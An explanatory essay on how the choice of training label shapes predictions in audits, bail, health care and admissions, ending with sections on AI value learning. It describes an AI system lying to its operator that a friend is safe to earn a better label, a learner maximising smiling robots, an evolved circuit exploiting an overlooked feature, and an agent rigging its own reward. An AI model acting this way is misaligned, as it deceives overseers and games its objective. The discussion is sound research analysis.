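The two labels rank returns in the same order only if differences in size don't outweigh differences in probability. An agency that uses the yes-or-no label in effect treats a $300 mistake as equal to a $15,000 one. This might suit an agency that mainly wants to avoid troubling honest taxpayers, since fewer of its audits would find nothing. A compromise is to count only errors above a threshold, but the agency then has to choose the threshold. If it chose $1,000, it would audit return A.

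Elzayn and colleagues mention 2022 research by Emily Black and others on how the choice of what to predict affects the distribution of audits across income levels. The same choice arises in university admissions. Predicting whether applicants will graduate favours people who are unlikely to fail, while predicting their final grades also favours people with a chance of an outstanding result.

### Arrest as a proxy for crime

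American judges often see a risk score when they decide whether to detain someone after an arrest. They want to know whether the person will commit another crime, but developers train the models behind these scores on later arrests and convictions, because nobody has a full record of crime. Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024), in *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, show that giving such a model more information can make it worse at predicting crime, even when the information is accurate and helps predict arrests.

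Suppose two people each have four past arrests but live in areas with different levels of policing. People's behaviour changes, so suppose also that the number of offences each commits next year averages three plus a tenth of the number they committed in the past.

| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Past arrests | 4 | 4 |
| Chance that an offence leads to arrest | 1 in 2 | 1 in 5 |
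| Estimated past offences | 8 | 20 |
| Expected offences next year | 3.8 | 5.0 |
| Expected arrests next year | 1.9 | 1.0 |

Suppose two people have each been arrested four times, but one lives in a neighbourhood with more police. It takes fewer offences to be arrested four times there, so that person will probably commit fewer offences in future. A model that sees only past arrests gives both people the same score. Adding the neighbourhood makes the model's predictions of arrest more accurate, but it then ranks the person who will probably commit fewer offences as the greater risk.

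There is good evidence that arrests and penalties depend on place as well as behaviour. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues cite research in Seattle, where concentrated policing led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for white people who did. Other researchers measured speeding from mobile phone movements and found that the number of tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after they allowed for how much people sped.

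### When an accurate feature makes decisions worse

A short calculation shows when this happens. Let s be the score a model learns from the file without the extra feature, and s + d the score with it, so d is the adjustment the feature makes. Among people whose files are otherwise the same, d averages zero. Put the label Y and the criterion V on the same scale. Adding the feature then changes the average squared error on the criterion by

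E[(s + d − V)²] − E[(s − V)²] = E[d²] − 2E[dV].

The same calculation for the label gives −E[d²], so predictions of the label improve unless the feature makes no difference. If d is unrelated to V among otherwise similar people, E[dV] is zero and the error on the criterion rises by as much as the error on the label falls. If d tends to be high where V is low, the error on the criterion rises by more. The error on the criterion falls only if E[dV] is more than half of E[d²].

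Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive a simpler rule for features that enter the score linearly, so that each extra unit changes the score by the same amount. An analyst should leave a feature out if, among people who are otherwise the same, it correlates positively with the label and negatively with the criterion, or the reverse. Any feature that meets this condition is harmful, but one that correlates with the criterion in the right direction can also do harm if the correlation is weak. If the label is the criterion plus independent noise, E[dV] equals E[d²], and extra information improves both predictions.

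Arrest records don't show how a feature relates to crime. In the example, if people in the heavily policed area committed six offences a year plus a tenth of their past total, the first person's expected offences would be 6.8, and including the neighbourhood would improve the ranking. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues tested a range of such assumptions on 25,918 real felony arrests from a large American county, with simulated records of later crime. The model without the neighbourhood was better when people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age and arrest history, and the model with it was better when they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend.

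The researchers tested the idea more directly on the partly synthetic health data that Obermeyer and colleagues released, because those data include illness as well as cost. They trained two models to predict cost, one using 150 inputs and the other using only the 128 that described current health, leaving out past costs, age, sex and race. They counted how many patients selected by each model had at least three chronic diseases the following year. The model with fewer inputs found more of these patients, and selected more Black patients, however many places the programme had. Past costs help predict future costs partly because they reflect who tends to get expensive care, which isn't the same as who needs it.

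Leaving out race doesn't always help. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* describes a risk score whose inputs included family history, which was less completely reported for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. Adding race improved calibration and raised the proportion of Black participants in the higher-risk half from 66.1 to 74.4 per cent. The problem was in an input, and race helped the model correct for it.

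Zanger-Tishler and colleagues recommend, where possible, recording the true outcome for a small sample and using it to decide which features to include. An admissions office can do this only if it has decided which outcome it wants. Suppose that, among applicants to the university with the same grades and test scores, coming from a poor district predicts lower income but more years of public service. An office that trains its model on income should include the district if it wants high earners, but leave it out if it wants graduates who go into public service.

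## Outcomes that are missing, late or changed by the decision

An admissions office that has chosen an outcome, such as first-year grades, still has to decide which version of it to predict. It has grades only for the applicants it admitted, and those grades partly reflect the help the university gave each student. If the office cares more about careers, it will have to wait decades for the outcome it wants. Even accurate labels can therefore measure something other than what the office wants to predict.

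### Results that nobody recorded

A university never learns how the applicants it rejected would have done, and a hospital has no test results for patients its doctors didn't test. Computer scientists call outcome data like this selective labels, because an earlier decision determines which outcomes are recorded. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) gives the example of bail. If a judge detains someone before trial, nobody can find out whether that person would have failed to appear in court.

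Let S = 1 denote cases with a recorded outcome. A model trained on these cases estimates E[Y | X, S = 1], but the office needs E[Y | X]. The two are equal if the people with recorded outcomes are typical of everyone with the same file, which is unlikely if an interviewer picked the more impressive applicants. Suppose the university admitted 60 per cent of the applicants with a certain file, and 80 per cent of those admitted passed their first year. The pass rate for all applicants with that file could be anything from 48 per cent, if none of the rejected would have passed, to 88 per cent, if all of them would have. Collecting more records of the same kind doesn't narrow this range.

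Missing results can reverse a ranking. Suppose an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, shows one kind of heart disease but not another. The hidden kind affects 5 per cent of patients, whether their ECG is normal or abnormal. The visible kind affects another 30 per cent of patients with an abnormal ECG and none with a normal one. Doctors test 90 per cent of patients with an abnormal ECG. Among those with a normal ECG, they test 80 per cent of patients with hidden disease, who tend to look ill, and 5 per cent of the rest.

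| Share with heart disease | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 5% | 35% |
| Tested patients | 46% | 35% |
| Untested patients | 1% | 35% |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG signals higher risk than an abnormal one. This holds among tested patients because doctors rarely test someone with a normal ECG unless they have another reason for concern. But the pattern is badly wrong for untested patients, whom the hospital would want the model to screen.

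Schubert, Håkansson and Obermeyer (2026), in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found such a reversal in real emergency patients. They trained three models to predict from an ECG whether a patient would receive a stent or bypass within ten days. The training data came from the 2,437 visits in which doctors examined the patient's arteries with a catheter. In another 65,854 visits, the patient had neither this examination nor a stress test. The researchers measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model gives a random patient with the outcome a higher score than a random patient without it, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored 0.74 to 0.77 among the examined patients but only 0.38 to 0.48 among the untested patients, for whom the researchers used major cardiac events within 30 days as a stand-in for missed disease.

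The result depended heavily on the label. The researchers used records from a hospital in Chongqing to train more models on separate diagnoses, then applied them to the same untested patients. Models trained on three types of heart attack scored 0.68 to 0.71. A model trained on unstable angina, which can occur with a normal ECG, scored 0.31, and one trained on a broad label combining angina with heart attacks scored 0.52.

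Hidden disease may not be the whole explanation. Schubert and colleagues expected one of the three types of heart attack to be harder to see on an ECG, yet the model trained on it did nearly as well as the others. The angina label also excludes patients with heart attacks, so its model may have learned to treat signs of a heart attack as evidence against angina. Whatever the explanation, a model trained on a narrower label that covers only visible disease can't find hidden disease.

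### What assumptions can recover

Researchers usually fill in missing outcomes by predicting them from similar cases, as Gaebler and colleagues did for applicants who never enrolled. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) sets out two assumptions this requires. Among people with the same recorded facts, whether an outcome is missing must be unrelated to what it would have been, and every kind of person must have had some chance of selection. Without these assumptions, the paper's results give only a range of possible answers.

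Schubert and colleagues tested a related correction in a simulation, giving more weight to tested patients whose ECGs resembled those of untested ones, but the ranking stayed reversed. Weighting worked only when it used the true chance that doctors would test each patient, which depended partly on information that the doctors had and the model lacked.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) warns that standard corrections often fail even when the file contains everything the decision-maker knew. One likely reason is that some kinds of people are never selected. If a university admits nobody with failing school grades, weighting the data cannot show how such people would do. The paper proposes using cases on which experts consistently agree and treating their shared decision as the label. A model would then learn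 to treat a file that every reader would reject as a failure. This is sensible for hopeless applications, but it preserves any mistake that all the readers make.

Differences between decision-makers can help too. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes research on bail that uses the near-random assignment of cases to lenient and strict judges. Suppose an admissions office deals out files at random to two readers. The strict reader admits 30 per cent of applicants, who go on to average 3.4 in their first year. The lenient reader admits 50 per cent, who average 3.2. If the lenient reader would admit everyone the strict one would, the extra 20 per cent must average

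(0.5 × 3.2 − 0.3 × 3.4) / 0.2 = 2.9.

The comparison reveals nothing about the half of applicants whom both readers would reject. To learn about them, the office would have to admit some, as the US Army Air Force did when it waived its aptitude requirement for a sample of pilot applicants, most of whom failed.

Sometimes researchers know the overall total even though many individual results are missing. Balachandar, Garg and Pierson (2024), in *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing*, studied 54,746 women aged 45 or under in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Over ten years, 51 per cent of them had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed breast cancer in 3 per cent of those. National statistics suggested a rate of about 2 per cent among all the women, so the rate among those without a mammogram should be about

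(2 − 0.51 × 3) / 0.49 ≈ 1 per cent.

Their method extends a correction that the economist James Heckman devised in the 1970s. Heckman's correction models the decision and the outcome together and allows unrecorded factors to influence both, but on its own it relies heavily on assumptions about the shape of the distributions. Balachandar and colleagues added the known total and also assumed that some traits, such as height, affect testing only through the risk of disease.

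Without the known total, the model's predicted cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. The younger women who had mammograms were an unusually high-risk group. With the total, the model learned a more plausible age trend. The researchers also checked its predictions for women without a mammogram who came back for a later visit. Among them, 4.1 per cent of the fifth with the highest predicted risk developed cancer, compared with 1.6 per cent of the fifth with the lowest. This is encouraging, although the women who came back may not be typical. Universities have no equivalent total, because nobody knows the average grade that all rejected applicants would have earned.

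### Outcomes that the decision changed

Even when outcomes are recorded for everyone, they can mislead because an earlier decision affected them. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, describes a well-known case from 1995. Rich Caruana was on a team building models to help doctors decide which pneumonia patients to admit to hospital. His neural network predicted deaths well, with an AUC of 0.86, but another program trained on the same data learned the rule that asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death. Doctors said the likely cause was that asthmatics often went straight into intensive care, where aggressive treatment saved many of them. A hospital that used the network's predictions to decide whom to admit might have sent asthmatics home.

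Nobody had miscounted the deaths. The network correctly predicted who would die given the care that patients like them usually received, while doctors wanted to know who would die if everyone received the same care. Suppose the true risks were as follows, and that in the past all asthmatics went into intensive care and no other patients did:

| Risk of death | Asthmatics | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
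| Recorded | 5% | 10% |
| Without intensive care, Y(0) | 15% | 10% |
| With intensive care, Y(1) | 5% | 6% |
| Reduction from intensive care, Y(0) − Y(1) | 10 points | 4 points |

A model trained on the records would give asthmatics the lowest priority for intensive care, although they have the highest risk without it and benefit most from it. An outcome such as Y(0) or Y(1) is counterfactual if it describes what would have happened under a decision that nobody made.

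The version an organisation should predict depends on what it is deciding. *Ground(less) Truth* distinguishes offers of help from offers of opportunity. A school that gives tutoring to struggling pupils wants to know who would fail without it, which is Y(0). A bank wants to know who would repay a loan if it granted one, which is Y(1). Neither outcome alone shows how much difference the decision makes.

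### Success and gain

University admission seems to be an opportunity, so Y(1) looks like the natural target. Suppose the office has two places and four applicants, and knows each one's chance of a successful career:

| Applicant | If admitted | If rejected | Gain from admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 85% | 5 points |
| B | 80% | 70% | 10 points |
| C | 65% | 45% | 20 points |
| D | 50% | 20% | 30 points |

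Ranking by predicted success gives A, B, C, D, and ranking by gain gives the reverse order. If the office admits A and B, it can expect 0.90 + 0.80 + 0.45 + 0.20 = 2.35 successful careers among the four. If it admits C and D, it can expect 2.70. The second choice produces more successes overall, but the university's own graduates would look worse, with 1.15 expected successes instead of 1.70. The office can't use career records to decide whether to select the people most likely to succeed or those whose chances admission would improve most.

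Gains are also harder to estimate, because each applicant is either admitted or rejected, so nobody sees both results. The office would need to compare similar applicants who received different decisions, as Chetty and colleagues did with applicants on waiting lists at elite colleges.

In the example, the people with the worst prospects also gain the most. Anti-poverty programmes often seem to assume this when they give money to the poorest households. Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues (2022), in *Targeting Impact versus Deprivation*, tested the assumption with data on 4,749 households eligible for a charity's cash transfers in rural Kenya, where the timing of the transfers varied at random. From the same background facts about each household, they predicted its consumption without a transfer and how much a transfer would raise it. They then compared the half with the lowest predicted consumption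 with the half with the largest predicted gain. Some households were in both halves.

Consumption per person was 45 per cent lower in the poorest half of households than in the half that gained most from the transfers. But the transfers raised consumption 64 per cent more in the second group than in the first. Some very poor households may lack the skills or opportunities to make the most of the money. Household size was the best predictor of both need and gain. Without transfers, larger households were better off than smaller ones, and transfers also helped them more.

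An extra dollar presumably matters more to a poor household, so a larger gain in consumption isn't automatically a better use of money. Haushofer and colleagues therefore calculated which households a planner would choose under different degrees of concern for the poor. In the final version of the article (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025), they conclude that targeting by deprivation alone is unattractive in this setting unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive".

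This is good evidence that need and gain can diverge, but it comes from one programme. The 2022 paper mentions a study of cash transfers in Niger that found no such trade-off. The paper also shows that predictions of gain are easy to get wrong. Households selected using simpler statistical methods benefited less than those selected using the researchers' preferred method, mainly because the simpler methods greatly overestimated the gains of the households they selected.

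### Correcting several errors at once

*Ground(less) Truth* brings these problems together in a list of five sources of what it calls target variable bias, which are systematic differences between the outcome that decision-makers care about and the label in the data. All five could affect a university that uses past grades to decide which students to tutor:

| Source | What goes wrong | Example |
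|---|---|---|
| Outcome measurement error | The recorded outcome differs systematically from the one of interest | Grades reward students who choose easy courses |
| Intervention effects | Past decisions changed the outcome | Tutored students passed because of the tutoring |
| Selective labels | The record shows the outcome only under the decision that someone took | Nobody knows how tutored students would have done alone |
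| Selection bias | Past decisions favoured some kinds of people, so the data over- or under-represent them | Few untutored students came from weak schools |
| Confounding | Something missing from the file influenced both the decision and the outcome | Advisers sent the most motivated students to tutoring |

Measurement error can arise in any prediction task. The other four arise only when the decision can affect the outcome, which is true of most decisions that organisations want help with.

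A proxy's error rates can also depend on the decision. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Prediction Under Outcome Measurement Error*, reanalysed the data that Obermeyer and colleagues released on health-care cost as a proxy for need. Among patients outside the care programme, cost wrongly indicated high need for 37 per cent of patients without high need and missed 39 per cent of patients with it. Among patients in the programme, the figures were 64 and 13 per cent, probably because closer supervision raises costs. The rates for all patients were 37 and 38 per cent, so a correction based on them would be about right for patients outside the programme but badly wrong for those in it.

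Guerdan and colleagues propose a method that corrects for measurement error and past decisions together. Suppose the university wants to predict who would truly master the first-year material without tutoring, but has only pass marks. Among untutored students, a share α of those who haven't mastered it pass anyway, and a share β of those who have mastered it fail. The method has three steps:

1. Estimate α and β for untutored students.
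2. Estimate each student's chance of going untutored, given the file.
3. Train a model on the untutored students, giving more weight to kinds of student who usually got tutoring, and change the penalty for errors to allow for wrong labels.

To see how the last step works, write L₁ for the penalty a prediction would receive if the student had truly mastered the material, and L₀ for the penalty if not. The method replaces the penalty for a recorded pass with

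[(1 − α)L₁ − βL₀] / (1 − α − β),

and the penalty for a recorded fail with the same expression after swapping α with β and L₁ with L₀. If α is 0.1 and β is 0.3, a pass counts as 1.5L₁ − 0.5L₀ and a fail as about 1.17L₀ − 0.17L₁. Students who have mastered the material pass 70 per cent of the time, so their average penalty is

0.7 × (1.5L₁ − 0.5L₀) + 0.3 × (1.17L₀ − 0.17L₁) ≈ L₁,

which is what it would have been with correct labels. The wrong labels cancel out on average.

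The university can estimate α and β if, for example, it can identify some students who certainly haven't mastered the material and some who certainly have. The first group's pass rate is α, and the second group's failure rate is β. If the university can identify only one of these groups, it can use the overall share of students who have mastered the material in place of the other.

In simulations with 60,000 cases, the method's predictions were 73 to 75 per cent accurate when Guerdan and colleagues supplied the true error rates, and 65 to 69 per cent accurate when the method had to estimate them. A model trained on the true outcomes reached 77 per cent, and one trained without correcting for either problem reached 47 to 56 per cent. They also tested the method on data from two real programmes, a health insurance lottery in Oregon and a job-training scheme, after adding errors to the labels.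 It performed poorly when they assumed that some people were certain to have the outcome; in the Oregon data, the highest predicted chance was only about 85 per cent.

The method also assumes that the file contains everything that influenced both past decisions and outcomes, and that error rates are the same for everyone who received the same decision. The first assumption fails if advisers notice motivation. Guerdan and colleagues acknowledge that the second can be unreasonable, including in the health-care case that motivated their work.

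### Outcomes that arrive too late

An office that wants to predict careers could wait 40 years for its labels, but by then universities and jobs would have changed. It could instead use a surrogate, an early outcome that stands in for a much later one, such as first-year grades for income at 35.

Correlation between the two isn't enough. Suppose each extra grade point goes with $10,000 more income, and a tutoring scheme raises grades by half a point. The surrogate implies that tutoring is worth $5,000 a year. This may be right if the tutors teach things that students go on using. If they only coach students for the examination, income may not change at all. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice set out a condition that rules out such cases. Among people with the same early outcome, the late outcome must not depend on whether they received the intervention:

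P(late outcome | early outcome, tutored) = P(late outcome | early outcome, not tutored).

Coaching breaks this condition, because a coached student with a B knows less than an uncoached one with a B.

A similar condition applies when an office ranks applicants. Suppose it began interviewing them three years ago. It can check whether interview scores predict first-year grades, and older records show how grades relate to income. It can combine these relationships to predict income from interviews only if, among students with the same grades, those who interviewed well later earn no more than the rest. If interviews reward charm, students who interviewed well probably do earn more.

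A single early outcome rarely captures every way an intervention works, so Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed combining several in *The Surrogate Index* (2019). An analyst trains a model on older data to predict the late outcome from the early ones. The prediction is the surrogate index. The analyst then calculates it for everyone in a recent experiment and compares the average for people who received the intervention with the average for those who didn't. The difference estimates the long-term effect if the early outcomes together satisfy Prentice's condition and relate to the late outcome in the same way in both datasets.

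The four economists tested the index on a job-training experiment in California that had followed people for nine years. Using employment in only the first year and a half, they could estimate the training's effect on average employment over all nine years, with standard errors 35 per cent smaller than when they used the actual nine-year outcome. But this is a favourable case, because early and late employment are the same kind of outcome. Predicting a lifetime of public service from first-year grades would be much harder. The index also requires long-term outcomes from an earlier group, so it can't help an office that never recorded service or hasn't decided what counts as service.

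In *Does Professor Quality Matter?* (2010), Scott Carrell and James West found that an early outcome, marks in an introductory course, was a clearly misleading measure of teaching at the US Air Force Academy. The academy randomly assigns students to instructors in required courses, so the keenest students aren't concentrated with particular instructors. Students must also take follow-on courses, so the researchers could see how each instructor affected later results. Students whose introductory mathematics instructors raised marks in that course tended to do worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses. In mathematics and science, students of more experienced and better-qualified instructors got lower marks at first and higher marks later. The pattern varied between subjects and was clearest in mathematics.

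One plausible explanation is that some instructors taught to the examination while others built a deeper understanding. Students' ratings of their instructors correlated with higher marks in the current course but predicted later marks poorly. People may similarly rate an AI assistant's advice highly before they have tried to follow it. Students who do well in introductory mathematics generally do well in later courses too, so an analyst who compared students rather than instructors would have thought the early mark a good surrogate. But an academy that promoted mathematics instructors on the basis of that mark would have tended to choose those whose students later did worse.

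## Learning a utility function from labelled outcomes

An AI system with a learned objective can search far more widely than an office that ranks whoever applies, and it may find or create outcomes unlike anything in its training data. Researchers have therefore asked whether labelled examples could ever teach such a system what to value.

### The proposal

A utility function gives every possible outcome a number. A system that maximises expected utility takes the action whose possible outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by their probabilities. Nobody knows how to write down a function that covers everything people care about, so in 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that would learn one. He called them value learners. A value learner starts with many candidate utility functions and a probability for each, which depends on the history h of what the agent has done and observed.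 It chooses actions that maximise

Σₕ P(h | actions) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h),

where the first sum covers possible histories and the second covers candidate functions.

Suppose an agent can spend a grant on research or on clinics, and there are two possible utility functions. Utility function A assigns 10 to research and 4 to clinics, and utility function B assigns 0 to research and 8 to clinics. If the two are equally likely, research is worth 5 on average and clinics 6, so the agent funds clinics. If a new label raises the probability of A to 80 per cent, research is worth 8 on average and clinics 4.8, so the agent switches to research.

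Dewey's design can in principle learn any utility function, as long as the designers supply P(U | h), which specifies what counts as evidence about that function. To do this, they must again choose a label. If they treat high income as evidence that a life went well, the agent will learn to pursue income. *What is ambitious value learning?* assumes, without defending the assumption, a similar model in which an AI system maximises an explicit utility function that it may have learned from data.

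### Features that never varied

*The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) examines the simplest version of the problem, in which people label outcomes as good or bad and the system generalises from the examples. Soares compares this to recognising cats. Nobody can write a good rule for spotting a cat in a video, but a program can learn one from labelled pictures.

Such a program can also learn the wrong rule. Soares retells a parable about a program that learned to tell pictures of woods with hidden tanks from pictures of empty woods. It did very well on pictures held back from training but badly on new ones. The photographers had taken the tank pictures on a cloudy day and the others on a sunny day, so the program had learned to recognise brightness.

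Now suppose the examples are happy people, labelled good, and suffering people, labelled bad. Every figure in them is a living person. Let s be how happy a figure looks, and let b be 1 if it has a brain and 0 if it doesn't. If u(s, b) fits the labels, so does

u(s, b) + (1 − b) × g(s)

for any function g, because b is 1 in every example and the extra term is always zero. The labels therefore reveal nothing about the value of a happy-looking figure without a brain. A learner that prefers simple formulas may well drop b altogether and value anything that looks happy.

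This would do little harm if the system only judged ordinary situations. But suppose it has $1 million to spend, making a person happy costs $10,000, and a robot with a fixed smile costs $100. It can produce 100 happy people or 10,000 smiling robots, and the learned function assigns higher utility to the robots. Soares quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warned that a system optimising only some of the variables "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values".

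Adding a rule against robots doesn't solve the problem, because the system will use the next easiest way to produce smiles, such as drugs. Testing may not reveal the problem if the tests leave out the same features. Soares gives a real example of a program exploiting something its designers had overlooked. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and error, to develop a circuit that would produce a regular signal. On real hardware, the resulting circuit used the tracks of a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby machines.

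The mathematical part of this argument is hard to dispute, but it doesn't show that a real system would pick a bad function from those that fit. That depends on how the system generalises.

### Asking about what the labels leave open

Soares concludes that a safe value learner would have to identify features that might matter but that its examples don't cover, and ask people about them. He calls this ambiguity identification. But any set of examples leaves out almost every feature of the world. He imagines a system that asks about wind patterns in its first week and differences in elevation in its second, and programmers who lose interest before it asks whether the happy figures need brains.

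One possible solution is for the system to ask only when the answer could change its plans. In the robot example, suppose the system assigns a 10 per cent chance to brains not mattering. The robots are then worth 0.1 × 10,000 = 1,000 on average and the people 100, so the system would build robots if it couldn't ask. If it can ask first, it will build robots only if brains don't matter, for an average of 0.1 × 10,000 + 0.9 × 100 = 1,090. The question is therefore worth 90, and the system should ask it if doing so reduces utility by less than that. A question about wind is worth nothing if the wind would be the same under both plans.

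This calculation gives sensible results only if the system starts with sensible probabilities. A system that assigned wind and brains the same probability of mattering would also consider plans that change the wind, and would have a reason to ask about it. At 10 per cent, the system would build the robots if asking the question reduced utility by more than 90, even though the robots are probably worthless by its own estimate.

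Soares suggests studying how people learn concepts from a few examples, and cites work by the psychologist Joshua Tenenbaum and colleagues. A child who hears three horses called "horse" doesn't conclude that the word means any animal. If it did, and one in 50 of the animals around her were a horse, three examples picked at random would all be horses only once in 125,000 times. But a value learner can't use this reasoning to infer that brains matter. No happy figures without brains existed when people collected its examples, so the happy figures in them would all have brains whether or not brains mattered.

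Soares also notes that a system with a good enough model of people might already contain the answer. This now seems less speculative, since a modern language model could easily generate the statement that people care more about brains than about breezes. Soares recognized that it is harder to design a system whose objective uses such knowledge in the right way.

### Labels for what the labeller saw

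Even a system that asked about every relevant feature could learn the wrong function if people labelled outcomes they couldn't see properly. In another of Soares's examples, a system has to hide its operator's friend from danger. It can take the friend to safety, or abandon the friend somewhere dangerous and spend the money it saves on the operator. Either way, it reports that the friend is safe, and the operator believes it.

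| | What happened | What the operator sees | True value | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan 1 | The friend is safe | A report that the friend is safe | 100 | 100 |
| Plan 2 | The friend is in danger, and the operator is richer | The same report, and $5,000 | −900 | 110 |

The values are invented, but the labels are in the order Soares expects. They clearly favour the second plan, and more labels from the same operator would only confirm this. Varied examples can help when labels fit many functions, but these labels fit only one, and it is a function of the wrong thing. The remedy is a labeller who can find out what happened to the friend.

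John Wentworth named a general form of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. He imagines an AI system that shows him snapshots of possible worlds and asks him to rank them, to learn what he wants. In one of the worlds, a genocide is taking place in a country he seldom hears about. Unless the system already treats the genocide as important enough to show him, he probably won't notice it, and he will rank that world about as highly as one without it. His ranking can depend only on the snapshots, even though he cares about the worlds themselves. *The pointers problem distilled*, a summary by another writer, concludes that a system trained only on such rankings would optimise people's estimates of what they value.

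What people value is a latent variable, in the sense used in the earlier measurement models. Wentworth adds that it is latent in people's own model of the world, which may not match the system's. Soares gives a simple example in which programmers train a system to make diamond by labelling outcomes according to how many carbon atoms are bonded to four others. The system later adopts a more detailed physics that has protons, neutrons and electrons, but no atoms, as basic objects. Unless it can work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon, its goal no longer refers to anything in its model. Diamond is an easy case because physicists know how the two descriptions correspond, whereas nobody has a similar translation for a word like "flourishing".

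### What unlimited data would identify

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2022) shows exactly how much several kinds of data reveal about a reward function. A reward function scores each step an agent takes, and the agent tries to maximise the total, usually giving later rewards less weight. The paper assumes unlimited data, a finite environment, and a learner that correctly models how people's choices depend on their rewards.

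| What the learner observes | What the data leave open |
|---|---|
| All the best actions in every situation | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Choices in which better actions are more likely | How rewards are divided between earlier and later steps, and between the possible results of one action |
| Error-free comparisons of any two stretches of behaviour | The scale of the rewards, sometimes more, and the value of impossible steps |
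| Comparisons in which errors are rarer when the difference is larger | Only the value of impossible steps |

Surprisingly, the last row means that a judge who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who never does. In the researchers' model, the chance of preferring B to A depends on how much better B is. A judge who prefers B 73 per cent of the time shows that B is better by about one unit, and 88 per cent means about two units. A perfect judge always prefers B, however small the difference, so their choices don't show how much better it is. An agent needs to know the size of such differences when it faces uncertainty, for example to choose between a certain middling result and an even chance of the best or the worst. But this advantage depends on knowing exactly how errors relate to differences in value.

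"Impossible steps" are events that can't happen in the training environment. Even perfect data of every kind in the table doesn't determine their rewards. This is a formal version of Soares's point about features that never vary.

Some of the other gaps are harmless. Suppose one reward function gives a student 10 points for graduating and nothing else. Another gives 4 points for good first-year grades, then 6 more if that student graduates or −4 if they drop out. Under both, a student with good grades gets a total of 10 for graduating and 0 for dropping out, so comparing whole careers can't show whether grades matter for their own sake. But the same behaviour is best under both functions. Skalse and colleagues build on a 1999 proof that this kind of change, called potential shaping, never affects which behaviour is best. They conclude that most data sources are good enough if the system will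 use the learned reward to find the best behaviour in the same environment.

A learned reward may fail in a new environment. Suppose a careers office always offers students a fellowship that leads half of them into research and half into teaching. From this behaviour, a system can learn that the fellowship is worth 5 on average, but the behaviour would be the same whether research is worth 10 and teaching 0, or the reverse. If research jobs disappear and every fellow becomes a teacher, the fellowship could be worth 0 or 10. Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend on an action's result and are learned from behaviour like this, the learned reward for an action could be anything wherever the action's consequences have changed. Labelling outcomes has an advantage over watching what people do, because direct comparisons of research with teaching would show which is worth more.

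### Separating preferences from mistakes

Those results require a correct model of how people make choices. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a system could learn without one. They represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's skills and biases. The system observes only the behaviour, p(R).

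Suppose a dean always admits the applicant with the higher grades. She may want good grades and be competent at getting them, want bad grades and reliably do the opposite of what would achieve her aim, or have no preference and follow a habit. All three explanations fit everything she does, and any reward function can fit any behaviour when paired with some planner. Even predicting her actions perfectly wouldn't let the system distinguish between these explanations, so further observation doesn't help.

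Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. The explanation in which the dean wants bad grades is almost as short as the one in which she wants good ones, because it adds only two minus signs. The explanation from habit is close to the shortest possible, since it needs little more than a list of what she does. The true explanation also has to state which of her actions are mistakes and how large they are. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this makes it longer than the absurd ones, but they present this as a conjecture.

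An earlier result by Tom Everitt and others can be used to show that if every reward function is possible, then whatever the system does, its loss under at least one of them will be at least half the largest possible loss.

The weak assumption that people usually get some of what they want would exclude the reversed explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative, because observation alone can't establish them. They point out that people must share some of these assumptions, because they often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes. But a weak assumption doesn't determine people's preferences precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. To learn what the chocolate was worth to them, a system would need to know how much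 of each bid was bias.

Using labels doesn't avoid the problem, because labelling an outcome as good is also behaviour. Suppose admissions readers have always rated athletes highly. They may value sport, or they may be biased towards confident people. If the university has never decided whether sport should count, nothing about its aims makes the ratings right or wrong.

### Labels the system can influence

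A system that learns and acts at the same time may be able to affect its own labels. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, illustrate this with a child who will pursue whichever career a parent recommends. The child can ask either parent. Becoming a banker earns an easy reward of 10 and becoming a doctor a reward of 1. What asking does depends on what the child expects the parents to say:

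| What the child expects | What asking does | Name for the process |
|---|---|---|
| Both parents will give the same answer, equally likely to be either | Reveals a fact that the child can't change | Uninfluenceable |
| Each parent's answer is a separate coin toss | The choice of parent can change the answer, but not the chance of each answer | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banker and the father doctor | The child picks a career by picking a parent | Riggable |

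In the last case, a child who maximises expected reward asks the mother, and would do so even if asking her lost the child a point under both reward functions, because 10 − 1 = 9 is still more than 1. The child accepts a pointless penalty to get an easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that, for every riggable process, there is some way of relabelling the possible rewards that would make the agent choose behaviour that is certain to do worse by all of them.

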